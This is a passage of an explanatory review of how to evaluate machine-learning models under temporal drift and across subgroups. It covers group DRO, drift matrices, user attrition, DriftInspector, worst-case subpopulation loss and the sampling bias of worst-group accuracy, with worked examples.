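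These drops are probably larger than usual, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell substantially, then set the cut-off date that produced the largest performance gap between the training years and the later ones.

Group DRO, with overlapping windows of consecutive training years as the groups, averaged 43.9 per cent accuracy on the satellite images and reached 36.6 per cent in the worst year, about ten points below standard training on both. This version is designed to protect accuracy in the hardest training period, and it does not specifically protect Africa or any other region where accuracy is low.

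A more recent test on news headlines found smaller differences between years. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) combined the predictions of eight pretrained language models. Their method weights the models so that errors grow slowly as the mix of correct answers moves away from that in the training data. They fitted the weights on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested the combination on headlines from 2016 to 2018. It scored 78.8 per cent overall and 77.2 per cent in the worst year, compared with 78.1 and 76.8 for weights from standard training.

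Of the six methods that Cetinkaya and colleagues compared, Group DRO had the smallest gap between the two scores (76.3 and 75.6 per cent) but also the lowest worst-year accuracy. A small gap between years is of little use if accuracy is lower in every year.

A reader could easily confuse worst periods with worst groups in the same study, which also reports results for classifying online comments as toxic or not. For the comments, the "worst" score is the lowest over demographic groups. The new method scored 72.1 per cent overall and 59.7 per cent in the worst group. This 12.4-point gap measures something different from the 1.6-point gap for headlines, which concerns the worst period.

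### Temporal drift matrices

A fixed split depends on one cut-off date. The temporal drift matrix in *Drift Happens* repeats the test for every possible cut-off. Developers first divide the timeline into periods. For each period they train a model on all the data up to and including it, and they then score every model on every period. Three periods might give this invented result:

| Training data | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
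|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| Periods 1–2 | 87% | 89% | 85% |
| Periods 1–3 | 86% | 88% | 90% |

Each row lists one model's scores over time, so the scores in a column are for different models on the same data. If developers stop training after period 1, their final-step score is 79 per cent, shown at the end of the first row. The scores below it show how much they would have gained by training on newer data.

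The in-distribution score is the mean of the matrix's diagonal, where each model is tested on held-out data from the last period of its training. This gives (88 + 89 + 90) / 3 = 89 per cent. The future score is the mean of the cells to the right of the diagonal, (84 + 79 + 85) / 3, or about 82.7 per cent. Decay is the difference between the two scores, about 6.3 points.

*Drift Happens* applies this to yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025. On the portraits, the models that were most accurate at first lost the most accuracy. The two larger convolutional networks, which detect small visual patterns anywhere in an image, scored 92 to 93 per cent in-distribution and lost almost 14 points on future years. The smallest of the simple networks, which have no built-in assumptions about image layout, started at 69.3 per cent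 and lost 7 points. The proposed explanation is that the more accurate networks rely on details that distinguish the sexes in one era but change with hairstyles, clothing and image quality.

A model with low decay can still perform poorly. The largest convolutional network decayed more than the simple network, but it still averaged 79.0 per cent on future years, the highest of all 21 models, compared with 62.3 per cent for the simple network. A developer who picked the model with the least decay would have chosen a much less accurate one.

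The averages also don't show how much the results depend on the cut-off year. When trained on data through 1944, the largest convolutional network scored 97.1 per cent on held-out portraits from that year and 80.2 per cent on later ones. When trained through 1978, it scored 85.9 per cent on portraits from that year and 91.4 per cent on later ones. Of the 21 models trained through 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978. The network therefore appears to get worse over time with one cut-off and better with the other. Some years may be harder than others, but establishing that requires other measures.

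Averaging over every cut-off is an incomplete answer because it includes models that nobody would use. Models trained on 1905 alone scored between about 45 and 51 per cent on later years, roughly the same as guessing. Their results count towards the future score along with those of models trained on decades of portraits.

A model that is steady on one task may not be steady on another. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, had the smallest decay of any model on the Amazon reviews but the second largest on the preprints.

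A full matrix requires training a new model for every period. The experiments took about 660 hours of processing on A100 GPUs, although most of the models were small. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) provides software that makes a similar comparison for health records with less computation. The software trains fast tree-based models on data from different periods or hospitals, tests them on the others and displays the scores as a heatmap.

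The matrices in *Drift Happens* don't separate scores by groups of people, so they can't show whether scores fell equally across groups. Developers could fill in one matrix per group from the same predictions, but each cell would then be calculated from fewer examples.

### When a model's errors change the later data

Using a model often changes the data it later receives, and researchers call prediction "performative" when this happens. Applicants who learn what a hiring model rewards may rewrite their CVs, and customers may leave a service that keeps misunderstanding them. All these tests leave out such effects, because they use the same later photographs or patients whatever the model does.

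*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) simulates people who adapt to a classifier. The simulation has a majority group A and a minority group B. Each person has ten numerical features, which average 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. A person is qualified if their features add up to more than their group's average total, which is 10 for A and 8 for B. Half of each group is therefore qualified, but a classifier that applies one cut-off to everyone will make many mistakes in at least one group.

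After each round of training, people altered five of their features to get a more favourable prediction, without changing whether they were qualified. The classifier then learned from the altered data. Peet-Pare and colleagues ran 30 rounds with standard training and 30 with distributionally robust training. The latter is related to group DRO but needs no group labels, because it gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss.

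| Training | Response to the model | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | very weak | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| Standard | stronger | 89.8% | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| Distributionally robust | very weak | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| Distributionally robust | stronger | 73.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% |

Under standard training, the classifier did little better than a coin toss for group B, and 30 rounds of retraining did not fix this. Robust training raised group B by 12 points when people responded more strongly, at a cost of 16 points for group A and about 11 overall. (The overall figures match a mix of five to one, slightly different from the 80 and 20 per cent that the paper gives.)

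The feedback seems to have done little to create the gap. Under standard training, the gap is about 35 points even when people barely respond to the classifier, because the two groups follow different rules from the start. The simulation does show, however, that repeated retraining can settle into a stable state that is bad for a minority. The final round's results also leave out earlier changes in accuracy. With the stronger response, overall accuracy under standard training dropped sharply before recovering to about 84 per cent.

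A model's errors can also pass to the next model through the training labels. Suppose the company that sorts customers' messages trains each new classifier on the topics the previous one assigned. If the old classifier confused complaints with orders in one language, the new one will learn to do the same. If the test labels also come from the old classifier, the repeated mistakes will count as correct in the final score.

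### Users who leave

In that simulation nobody leaves. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when people abandon a service that works badly for them. In their model, some of a group's users leave after each round and a fixed number of new ones arrive. If users leave in proportion to the errors they meet, the number of users in group $k$ follows

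$$n_{k,t+1} = n_{k,t}\,(1 - e_{k,t}) + b_k ,$$

where $e_{k,t}$ is the group's error rate and $b_k$ the number of newcomers. If the error rate stays constant, the group stops growing or shrinking when departures equal arrivals, so that $n_k e_k = b_k$ and

$$n_k = \frac{b_k}{e_k}.$$

If two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers per round and have error rates of 10 and 50 per cent, the first settles at 10,000 users and the second at 2,000. The second group never disappears, because people keep trying the service, but it shrinks to a sixth of the total. Overall accuracy is then 83.3 per cent among current users, compared with 70 per cent among newcomers, who are split equally between the groups.

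This difference always has the same direction in the model. Once the groups have settled, the overall error rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k e_k}{\sum_k n_k} = \frac{\sum_k b_k}{\sum_k b_k / e_k},$$

which is the harmonic mean of the groups' error rates, weighted by arrivals. A harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary mean. Whenever the groups' error rates differ, departures make the overall score better than the accuracy that an average newcomer meets.

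Retraining can widen the gap further, even between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example in which a model must predict one number for everybody, but the right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other. The loss is the squared distance from the right answer. When the groups are the same size, standard training produces a prediction of 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. If the first group gains a few extra users, the prediction moves slightly towards −1, that group's loss falls, and more of its members stay. If the share of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, a small surplus grows by a factor of $3/e$, or about 10 per cent, in every round, even when both groups gain equal numbers of newcomers.

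They found the same pattern in a simulated classification task. Both groups began with 1,000 users, gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and had similarly high accuracy. Under standard training, chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. In most runs, the smaller group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. Distributionally robust training kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80 per cent. Their stated aim was to limit the highest loss of any group in any round, which corresponds to the lowest cell in the hospital's grid, not to a final-step score.

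They also tested the idea with people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions, five with each method, on tweets with different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English. Paid online workers each retyped ten tweets in one variety or the other, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the software. The study collected 1,000 responses.

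For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would continue from 0.70 to 0.85. Ratings for the other tweets fell only slightly. Because retention compounds, this increase would eventually double the size of the group if the number of newcomers each round stayed constant. A group that keeps 70 per cent of its users each round settles at about 3.3 times the number of newcomers per round, and one that keeps 85 per cent settles at about 6.7 times.

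The study simulated user departures rather than observing them. The researchers assigned the tweets to workers, who did not necessarily speak the variety of English used in them, and simulated later user numbers from the workers' answers. The comments suggest that people valued help with slang more than help with common words, so accuracy on the training objective was an imperfect predictor of who would stay. The study makes it plausible that users leave because of poor predictions, but it does not measure how often they do.

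Subgroup accuracy partly protects against this effect, but only if the members who leave a subgroup resemble those who stay. For example, a voice assistant might have 1,000 users who each give it one command a day. Group A speaks with the accent that dominates the training data. Group B speaks with another accent, which is mild in half its members and strong in the rest.

| Users | Number at first | Accuracy at first | Number later | Accuracy later |
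|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 95% | 800 | 95% |
| Group B, mild accent | 100 | 90% | 100 | 90% |
| Group B, strong accent | 100 | 40% | 20 | 40% |
| All of group B | 200 | 65% | 120 | 81.7% |
| All users | 1,000 | 89% | 920 | 93.3% |

After 80 of the worst-served users give up, overall accuracy rises by more than 4 points, even though the assistant has not improved for anybody. Group B's accuracy and the worst-group accuracy across A and B both rise by almost 17 points. If everyone in group B left, overall accuracy would reach 95 per cent and group B's accuracy would be undefined.

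Counts show losses that the percentages miss. The assistant understood 890 commands a day at first and 858 later, and group B has lost 40 per cent of its members while group A has lost none. Developers can also keep a sample of commands from the original 1,000 users and run the current model on it. In this example, the model would still score 65 per cent on group B's commands in that sample. Such a sample goes out of date as language and habits change, so it can't replace a test on new data.

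People also leave because of price, a better competitor or a change of job, so a fall in a group's numbers does not by itself show that they left because of the model. It is a reason to ask former users why they left.

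## Choosing and finding the subgroups to score

The voice assistant was 65 per cent accurate for users in group B but 40 per cent accurate for half of them, which became clear only when the group was split further by strength of accent. Subgroup accuracy is measured only for the groups on a list, which developers usually write in advance. They can also run an algorithm that searches for groups on which the model's accuracy has changed, or calculate the lowest accuracy the model could have on any group above a given size.

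### Groups named in advance

Most lists of subgroups use a few familiar attributes, such as region, sex or age. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of how teams monitor deployed models, found that teams in four of its seven sessions with practitioners defined segments such as countries, customer cohorts or product categories and tracked each one separately. One reason is that distribution shifts often affect only some segments.

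Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, a guide to scoring groups of people separately, that the right list of subgroups depends on the purpose of the test. A confirmatory test checks whether a particular gap exists. It needs a few groups with plenty of examples in each, and it has to account for everything else that could affect performance. An exploratory test can cover more groups with less control over those other factors, and it suggests gaps to confirm later. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known tests are best understood as exploratory.

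They also distinguish social categories, such as race and gender, from properties that an observer can see, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Social categories matter because they shape people's lives and define some of the most disadvantaged groups. But their boundaries are contested, and a person's own answer may differ from the official record. Visible properties avoid some of these difficulties, but someone still has to define categories such as "short" hair, and an accuracy gap between hairstyles is weak evidence of a gap between genders.

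Test conditions matter as well as the choice of subgroups. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a developer who tests only on well-lit photographs will miss that gap even when scoring each skin tone separately.

Splitting subgroups further can only lower worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, because a group's accuracy is the weighted average of its parts' accuracies, so at least one part does no better than the whole. Suppose the hospital splits its 100 patients over 75 into those aged up to 85 and those who are older. The model is correct for 49 of the 70 younger patients and 11 of the 30 older ones. Worst-group accuracy drops from 60 per cent to about 37, although no prediction has changed. Two worst-group scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of subgroups.

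### Crossing groups with the correct answer

The benchmark by Koh and colleagues that includes the satellite images also includes CivilComments-WILDS, in which a classifier has to decide whether a comment on an online article is toxic. Paid online workers marked which comments mention each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Classifiers can learn to treat the mere mention of some identities as a sign of toxicity, and then flag harmless comments.

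To detect this, Koh and colleagues divided the comments about each identity by label, so that toxic comments that mention Muslims, for example, are scored separately from non-toxic ones. Eight identities and two labels give 16 groups, and the worst-group score is the lowest accuracy among them.

Eight groups would not have been enough, because a classifier can have the same accuracy on two groups while making opposite mistakes. For example, two identities might each have 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments. The classifier might correctly label 450 non-toxic and 350 toxic comments for the first identity, and 350 non-toxic and 450 toxic comments for the second. Its accuracy would be 80 per cent for both, but it would wrongly flag 50 non-toxic comments about the first identity and 150 about the second.

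In the real data, toxic comments are the minority for every identity, which makes the problem worse. The test set has 12,101 non-toxic comments that mention Christians and 1,260 toxic ones. A classifier that never flagged anything would classify about 91 per cent of them correctly while missing every toxic comment. The surgery models similarly had high accuracy for women but missed many complications.

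This design has costs:

- **Overlap.** A comment can mention several identities or none, so overall accuracy is no longer a weighted average of the group scores.
- **Merged groups.** To get at least 500 test comments in every group, Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the original test set and combined smaller identities. "Other religions" covers Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist identities, among others, and a single score for them could hide differences.
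- **Equal weight for both errors.** The lowest of the 16 scores treats a wrongly flagged comment and a missed toxic one as equally serious, and a moderator may disagree.
- **Delay.** Nobody can place an example in its group until the correct answer is known. The hospital would have to wait 15 days to find out which patients belong in the group "over 75 and returned".

The groups are also based on whom a comment mentions, so the scores can't measure how the classifier treats comments written by Black or Muslim people. The dataset is a useful example of how to design groups, but it is a poor test of how accuracy changes over time because most of its comments date from within a single year.

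### Intersections and missing group records

Scoring subgroups by one attribute at a time can hide poor performance on a subgroup defined by two attributes. Barocas and colleagues give the example of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial systems that classified gender from photographs of faces. Error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall.

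Combining attributes quickly produces many subgroups. Five regions, three age groups and two sexes make 30, and splitting each by a yes-or-no answer makes 60. Many will have few members in an ordinary test set. Buolamwini and Gebru found that women with darker skin made up only 7.4 per cent of one existing face dataset and 4.4 per cent of another, so they built their own from the parliamentary websites of three African and three European countries.

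The records often don't show who belongs to which group. Developers can collect new data and ask people directly, which gives the most reliable answers but costs the most. Barocas and colleagues add that this can place an extra burden on disadvantaged groups, whose members have to supply the data. Records from the system's own use are usually cheaper, and they represent the people it serves if the population has not changed much, but they may include few members of a small group. Reusing an old dataset or collecting material from the web makes it hard to ask for consent.

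The remaining option is to have paid workers or another model infer membership. Wrong guesses obscure differences between groups. If the true accuracy is 60 per cent for one group and 90 per cent for everyone else, and a fifth of the people assigned to the group don't belong there, its measured accuracy will be about 66 per cent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90). Under temporal shift, the model that infers membership can also become less accurate, and then a group's score may change because different people are assigned to it.

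Imposing labels on people also raises an ethical objection. Some may not want anyone to hold records of their group membership, even for a test meant to help them, because others could misuse the data.

### When the list goes out of date

A list of subgroups that suits the training years may not suit the final step. Barocas and colleagues describe social categories as unstable and specific to their time and culture, and official forms change with them. If a hospital adds a new ethnic category to its form, some patients who used to tick "other" will choose the new category instead. The accuracy for "other" can then change even if the model's prediction for each patient stays the same. Scoring a single period under both the old and the new categories shows how much of the change comes from the redefinition.

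New kinds of example can also appear inside an existing group. In the satellite data, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found that the later African images included many of houses and blocks of flats, which were absent from the earlier ones. This may partly explain why accuracy in Africa fell so far. A list of subgroups that combined region with building type would have helped to locate the problem, but developers with data only from the training years would have had little reason to single out African housing.

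The worst group can also change, as it did in the satellite data, so it is safer to keep scoring every group on the list, including those that currently do well.

### Searching for subgroups whose accuracy has changed

An algorithm can check far more combinations of attributes than a person would think to name. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) proposes DriftInspector, which compares accuracy at two points in time for every common combination.

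The method first describes each record by its attribute values, such as "female", "under 36" and "private sector", converting exact numbers to ranges. During training, it finds every combination of values that covers at least a set share of the records. With that share set at 1 per cent, the UCI Adult census data yield 192,099 subgroups from 14 attributes. Most overlap, since a woman under 36 in the private sector also belongs to "female", "under 36" and many other subgroups.

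Once the model is in use, developers choose a reference window, a period in which it performed as expected, and a current window with the latest labelled data. For each subgroup, DriftInspector calculates the difference in accuracy between the two windows. It then compares this difference with the amount of chance variation to expect in a group of that size. If the model is right about $c$ of a group's $n$ members in one window, the method estimates the group's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate as

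$$\hat a = \frac{c+1}{n+2}, \qquad v = \frac{\hat a\,(1-\hat a)}{n+3}.$$

With $R$ for the reference window and $C$ for the current one, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{|\hat a_R - \hat a_C|}{\sqrt{v_R + v_C}}.$$

Giobergia and colleagues count a subgroup as drifting if $t$ is above 5. The method raises an alarm if at least one subgroup is drifting. The whole population is one of the subgroups, so the method also checks for a general decline.

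Suppose accuracy on the hospital's patients over 75 falls from 60 to 40 per cent. With 100 such patients in each window, $t$ is about 2.9, which is too low to raise an alarm, but with 1,000 it is about 9.1, which is high enough. This fall needs just over 300 patients per window to pass the threshold. The threshold is this strict because false alarms would otherwise be common among thousands of comparisons.

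### A test with artificial drift

To test how well this works, Giobergia and colleagues needed data in which they knew which subgroup had changed. They trained a classifier on half of the Adult records and divided the other half into 30 batches to imitate the passage of time. In each experiment, they simulated outcome shift in one randomly chosen subgroup. They left the first ten batches alone, changed the correct answers for a growing share of the subgroup's records in the next ten, and kept that share constant in the last ten. They also ran experiments without drift to count false alarms.

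They compared DriftInspector with seven methods that monitor only overall performance. DDM, which raises an alarm when the overall error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far, was the best of these on the Adult dataset. The table includes F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method detects most real drifts and most of its alarms are correct.

| Result on Adult | DriftInspector | DDM |
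|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.902 | 0.797 |
| Drifts missed | 14.6% | 25.3% |
| False alarms when nothing had changed | 1.6% | 1.8% |

DriftInspector's advantage came from small subgroups. When the drifting subgroup made up about 10 per cent of the data or more, most methods were close to perfect, because a large change in a group of that size also shows up in the overall score. In a second set of experiments, the researchers used celebrity photographs and blurred those of one subgroup. F1 was 0.991 for DriftInspector and 0.892 for DDM.

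DriftInspector also performed poorly on the smallest groups. Each window covered five batches, or about 4,070 Adult records, so a subgroup with 1 per cent of the data had only about 41 members per window. By the formula, accuracy in a group of that size would have to fall from 90 per cent to just over 40 per cent to trigger an alarm.

An alarm does not always identify the right subgroup. In one experiment with the photographs, the subgroup that the researchers had blurred ranked 17th by $t$. Many of the subgroups above it were smaller groups inside it, so someone reading the list would have come close to the answer but would still have needed to work out which attributes mattered.

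These results probably overstate how well DriftInspector works. The artificial drift affected a combination of recorded attributes, which is what DriftInspector searches for, but a real failure may depend on something nobody recorded. The researchers also shuffled the Adult records, which come from a single survey, so nothing else changed over time. The rival methods were run only on overall performance. Running them on every subgroup would have been a closer comparison, but Giobergia and colleagues found that too slow (DriftInspector was about 100 times faster than the next fastest method).

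DriftInspector can also give more frequent false alarms than it did on Adult. In separate tests of drift that affected everyone, it gave false alarms in about 45 per cent of drift-free runs on one of four synthetic datasets, compared with 3 per cent for the best competing methods.

A test on real emails is less precise but more realistic. Giobergia and colleagues trained a spam filter on the earliest third of 33,716 emails, which included mail from the energy company Enron, and applied it to the rest. The share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged as spam did not rise over time overall, but among those containing the word "date" or "schedule", it rose from almost zero to more than 80 per cent. The cause was a new kind of automated internal message that began after the training period.

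In this real case, a steady overall error rate hid a failing subgroup, but the filter also missed more spam over time, so its overall accuracy probably did not stay level. DriftInspector found the failure because "schedule" was already common enough in the training emails to be on its list. If the new messages had shared only a new word, the list would have had no entry for them. Developers could rebuild the list from recent data, but a group that has just appeared has no earlier accuracy to compare with.

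Other methods search for subgroups without a fixed list of common combinations. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a search for the subgroup that differs most between two dates, above a minimum size chosen on clinical grounds. SHIFT, a method from *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has had an unacceptable decline in performance.

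### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li and colleagues do without a list of groups. They ask how high the model's average loss could be in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Developers choose $\alpha$ and the attributes that may define a subpopulation, such as age and type of admission. If $\ell(z)$ is the average loss among examples with attributes $z$, the worst-case subpopulation performance is

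$$L_\alpha = \max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(z)],$$

where $Q$ can be any subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$. Finding the maximum is simple once $\ell(z)$ is known: rank the examples by $\ell(z)$ and average the highest share $\alpha$ of them.

For example, the hospital could group its 2023 patients by type of admission and whether they live alone. If each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1 and each correct one as 0, the average loss equals the error rate.

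| Patients | Share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planned admission, live with others | 50% | 5% |
| Planned admission, live alone | 30% | 15% |
| Emergency, live with others | 10% | 25% |
| Emergency, live alone | 10% | 50% |
| All patients | | 14.5% |

For $\alpha$ = 10 per cent, the worst subpopulation is the last group, with an error rate of 50 per cent. For 20 per cent, it is all the emergency patients, at 37.5 per cent. For 30 per cent, it also includes a third of the patients in the second row, and the error rate is (0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.1 × 15) / 0.3 = 30 per cent. No group that is defined by these two attributes and contains at least 30 per cent of patients can have a higher error rate, even if nobody specified the group in advance.

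The same number bounds how far performance can fall when the mix of patients changes. With $\alpha$ = 20 per cent, the bound holds for every future mix in which no kind of patient becomes more than five times ($1/\alpha$) as common, provided the error rate for each kind stays the same.

Choosing $\alpha$ takes some judgment. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5 per cent. The average loss in the worst 5 per cent was up to six times the overall average. Developers can instead fix the highest loss they would accept and find the smallest subpopulation size that meets it. If the hospital accepts an error rate of 30 per cent, that size is 30 per cent of its patients.

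In real data, $\ell(z)$ is rarely measurable directly, because few examples share exactly the same attributes. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes. They use its predictions to find the worst share of the remaining data, and correct the result with the actual losses there. Then they swap the parts and average the results. Ranking patients by their individual losses would not help, because the classifier is wrong about 14.5 per cent of them, so the "worst 10 per cent" would consist entirely of mistakes.

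### Did earlier scores foresee the better satellite model?

Li and colleagues tested whether they could use this measure to choose a model for future data from past data alone. They compared four satellite image classifiers that had similar accuracy on held-out images from the training years. One used CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million images paired with text. The other three were pretrained on a much smaller image collection: a DPN-68, a DenseNet with standard training, and a DenseNet trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is meant to discourage reliance on patterns that hold in only some of the data.

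| Model | Earlier accuracy | Earlier average loss | Later accuracy | Later accuracy, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The models had nearly the same accuracy on earlier images. A developer who chose by average loss would have picked the IRM network, which had the lowest overall accuracy on later images. CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss on the earlier images, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations got smaller, and it was the most accurate on later images, both overall and in Africa. Two further comparisons, between weaker versions of CLIP and older networks of similar accuracy, had the same outcome.

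The earlier scores predicted which model would hold up better, but the evidence is narrow. CLIP held up better in all three comparisons, and Li and colleagues included it because earlier work had found it robust. The results would be more persuasive if the measure had also predicted which unrelated models would hold up better.

The choice of loss is a second difficulty. Li and colleagues used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident errors, and left accuracy to future work. CLIP's average loss was originally only 1.6. To remove this advantage, they adjusted the confidence of its predictions until its average loss matched the highest among its rivals. This does not change accuracy, but if it made CLIP less confident, as the small spread of its losses suggests, it would also have reduced its most extreme losses. That could explain part of CLIP's lead in worst-case loss.

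A classifier that gave all 62 categories equal probability, for example, would have a loss of $\ln 62$, or about 4.1, on every image. Its worst-case loss would be lower than the 6.07 of VGG-11, one of the older networks, for $\alpha$ = 10 per cent, even though VGG-11 was right about half the time. Li and colleagues also found that their second model underestimated the largest losses. They argue that this put CLIP at a disadvantage in the comparison, because the underestimate was greater for the other models.

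The measure also did not predict how poorly models would perform on later data. CLIP still misclassified 62 per cent of later images from Africa. Worst-case loss on old data covers only new mixes of the examples in that data.

### The cost of labels and group records

All of these methods of checking the final step need correct answers for recent cases, and those can be slow to arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives two examples: fraud, which may be discovered only after an investigation or a customer's report, and loan defaults, which happen months after the lending decision. Many teams therefore monitor changes in the inputs, although these are only weakly related to losses in performance. If answers arrive later for one group than for another, the groups' latest scores will describe different periods.

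Small groups make labelling expensive. To get 300 labelled examples from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the data, developers need to label about 15,000 examples chosen at random. If they already know which examples belong to the group, they can label 300 of them directly, as long as they weight each group by its true share of the data when they calculate overall accuracy. They can't do this when group membership depends on the correct label, as it does for toxic comments about one religion.

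Scoring named groups requires the least recorded information, since one reliable attribute is enough to start. DriftInspector needs many attributes for every example, labels for each new window, and someone to investigate the alarms. Worst-case subpopulation performance also needs recorded attributes, and enough data to train a second model. It can rank models before any recent labels exist, but the ranking reflects only what is in the old data.

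## Sampling error in small groups and in the worst-group score

The main technical objection to subgroup scores is that the fewer labelled examples a group has, the more its measured accuracy depends on chance. A low score may mean that the model does poorly on the group, or only that the test happened to include unusually many of its difficult examples. The worst-group score makes this problem worse because it is the lowest of several uncertain scores.

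### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model is right about a share $a$ of a large population, and developers test it on $n$ examples drawn at random. The measured accuracy would vary from one sample to the next. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For a model that is 80 per cent accurate, the standard error of measured accuracy is 0.4 points with 10,000 test examples and 4 points with 100. About 95 per cent of samples give an accuracy within two standard errors of the true value, which is 0.8 points for the larger sample and 8 points for the smaller. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

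In the hospital's 2023 test, the standard error is 1.1 points for overall accuracy and 4.9 points for the 100 patients over 75. The classifier was right about 60 of them, but its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 69 per cent. This range may be too narrow, because the formula assumes the examples are independent. If some patients were discharged several times in the year, the classifier probably made the same mistake about them more than once.

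The final step usually has the least data. The hospital could get a more current result by testing on only the last three months of 2023, but it would then have about 25 patients over 75, and the standard error of the accuracy for that group would be almost 10 points.

Late labels reduce the number further and can also distort the score. For patients discharged in the past 15 days, the hospital knows who has returned but not yet whether the others will. If it scored only the known outcomes, every recent patient in the score would be one who returned, so it has to leave out all the recent discharges.

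### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Suppose a model is 80 per cent accurate for each of ten groups, and developers test it on 100 examples from each. Some scores will be above 80 per cent by chance and others below. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the ten scores, will average about 74 per cent. There is a 60 per cent chance that at least one group will score below 75 per cent.

If $G$ groups have the same true accuracy $a$ and the same standard error $s$, the expected worst-group score is roughly

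$$\mathbb{E}[W] \approx a - c_G\, s,$$

where $c_G$ depends only on the number of groups. It is 0.56 for two groups, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. In the example, 80 − 1.54 × 4 gives 73.8.

The bias therefore grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the number of examples in each group increases. In every row of this table, the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent for every group.

| Test set | Standard error per group | Expected worst-group accuracy |
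|---|---|---|
| 5 groups of 2,000 | 0.9 points | 79% |
| 10 groups of 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78% |
| 10 groups of 100 | 4.0 points | 74% |
| 50 groups of 100 | 4.0 points | 71% |

For this reason, worst-group scores from benchmarks with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable. The same model would score 8 points lower on the last test set than on the first.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. If developers have 1,000 examples per group from the training years but only 100 from the final step, worst-group accuracy will appear to fall by about 4 points even if nothing has changed. They can correct for this by repeatedly drawing 100 examples per group from the earlier data and averaging the worst-group accuracy across draws.

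The bias is small when one group is much worse than the rest, because that group will have the lowest accuracy in almost every sample. For example, accuracy on later satellite images from Africa has a standard error of only 0.9 points and is more than 20 points below that of the next-worst region.

### When chance decides which group is worst

If the groups have similar scores, chance also determines which one scores lowest. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, found this when they measured coverage, which is related to accuracy. Their classifiers gave each image a set of possible labels meant to include the correct one 90 per cent of the time. A group's coverage is the share of its images whose set includes the correct label. The researchers tested four groups of bird pictures and four groups of celebrity photographs.

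A label enters the prediction set if its score passes a threshold. When all groups shared one threshold, coverage was uneven, and for an ordinary model the same group came last in 85 to 100 per cent of evaluations. Separate thresholds for each group made coverage nearly equal. The group that came last most often then did so in 30 to 41 per cent of evaluations, compared with the 25 per cent expected if all four groups were equally likely to come last.

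With separate thresholds, coverage averaged 90.2 per cent across the groups, but the lowest group's coverage averaged 87.3 per cent. Sampling error, rather than a failure to protect the worst group, accounts for nearly all of this shortfall from the 90 per cent target. Octadion and colleagues simulated a method that truly meets the target in every group. Its lowest group score averaged 87.0 per cent with the bird data's group sizes and 88.5 per cent with the celebrity data's, close to the real results of 86.6 and 88.0 per cent.

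A developer who collects more training data for the group with the lowest accuracy may be responding to chance. To check, the developer can draw many random samples from the test set, with replacement, and count how often each group has the lowest accuracy.

### Averaging the lowest few scores

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied worst-group accuracy with image datasets whose number of groups they could choose. They redrew photographs of birds, plants, aircraft and other subjects in different visual styles, such as "cloud" or "Chinese art". Combining $K$ kinds of subject with $K$ styles gives $K^2$ groups, so 12 of each gives 144.

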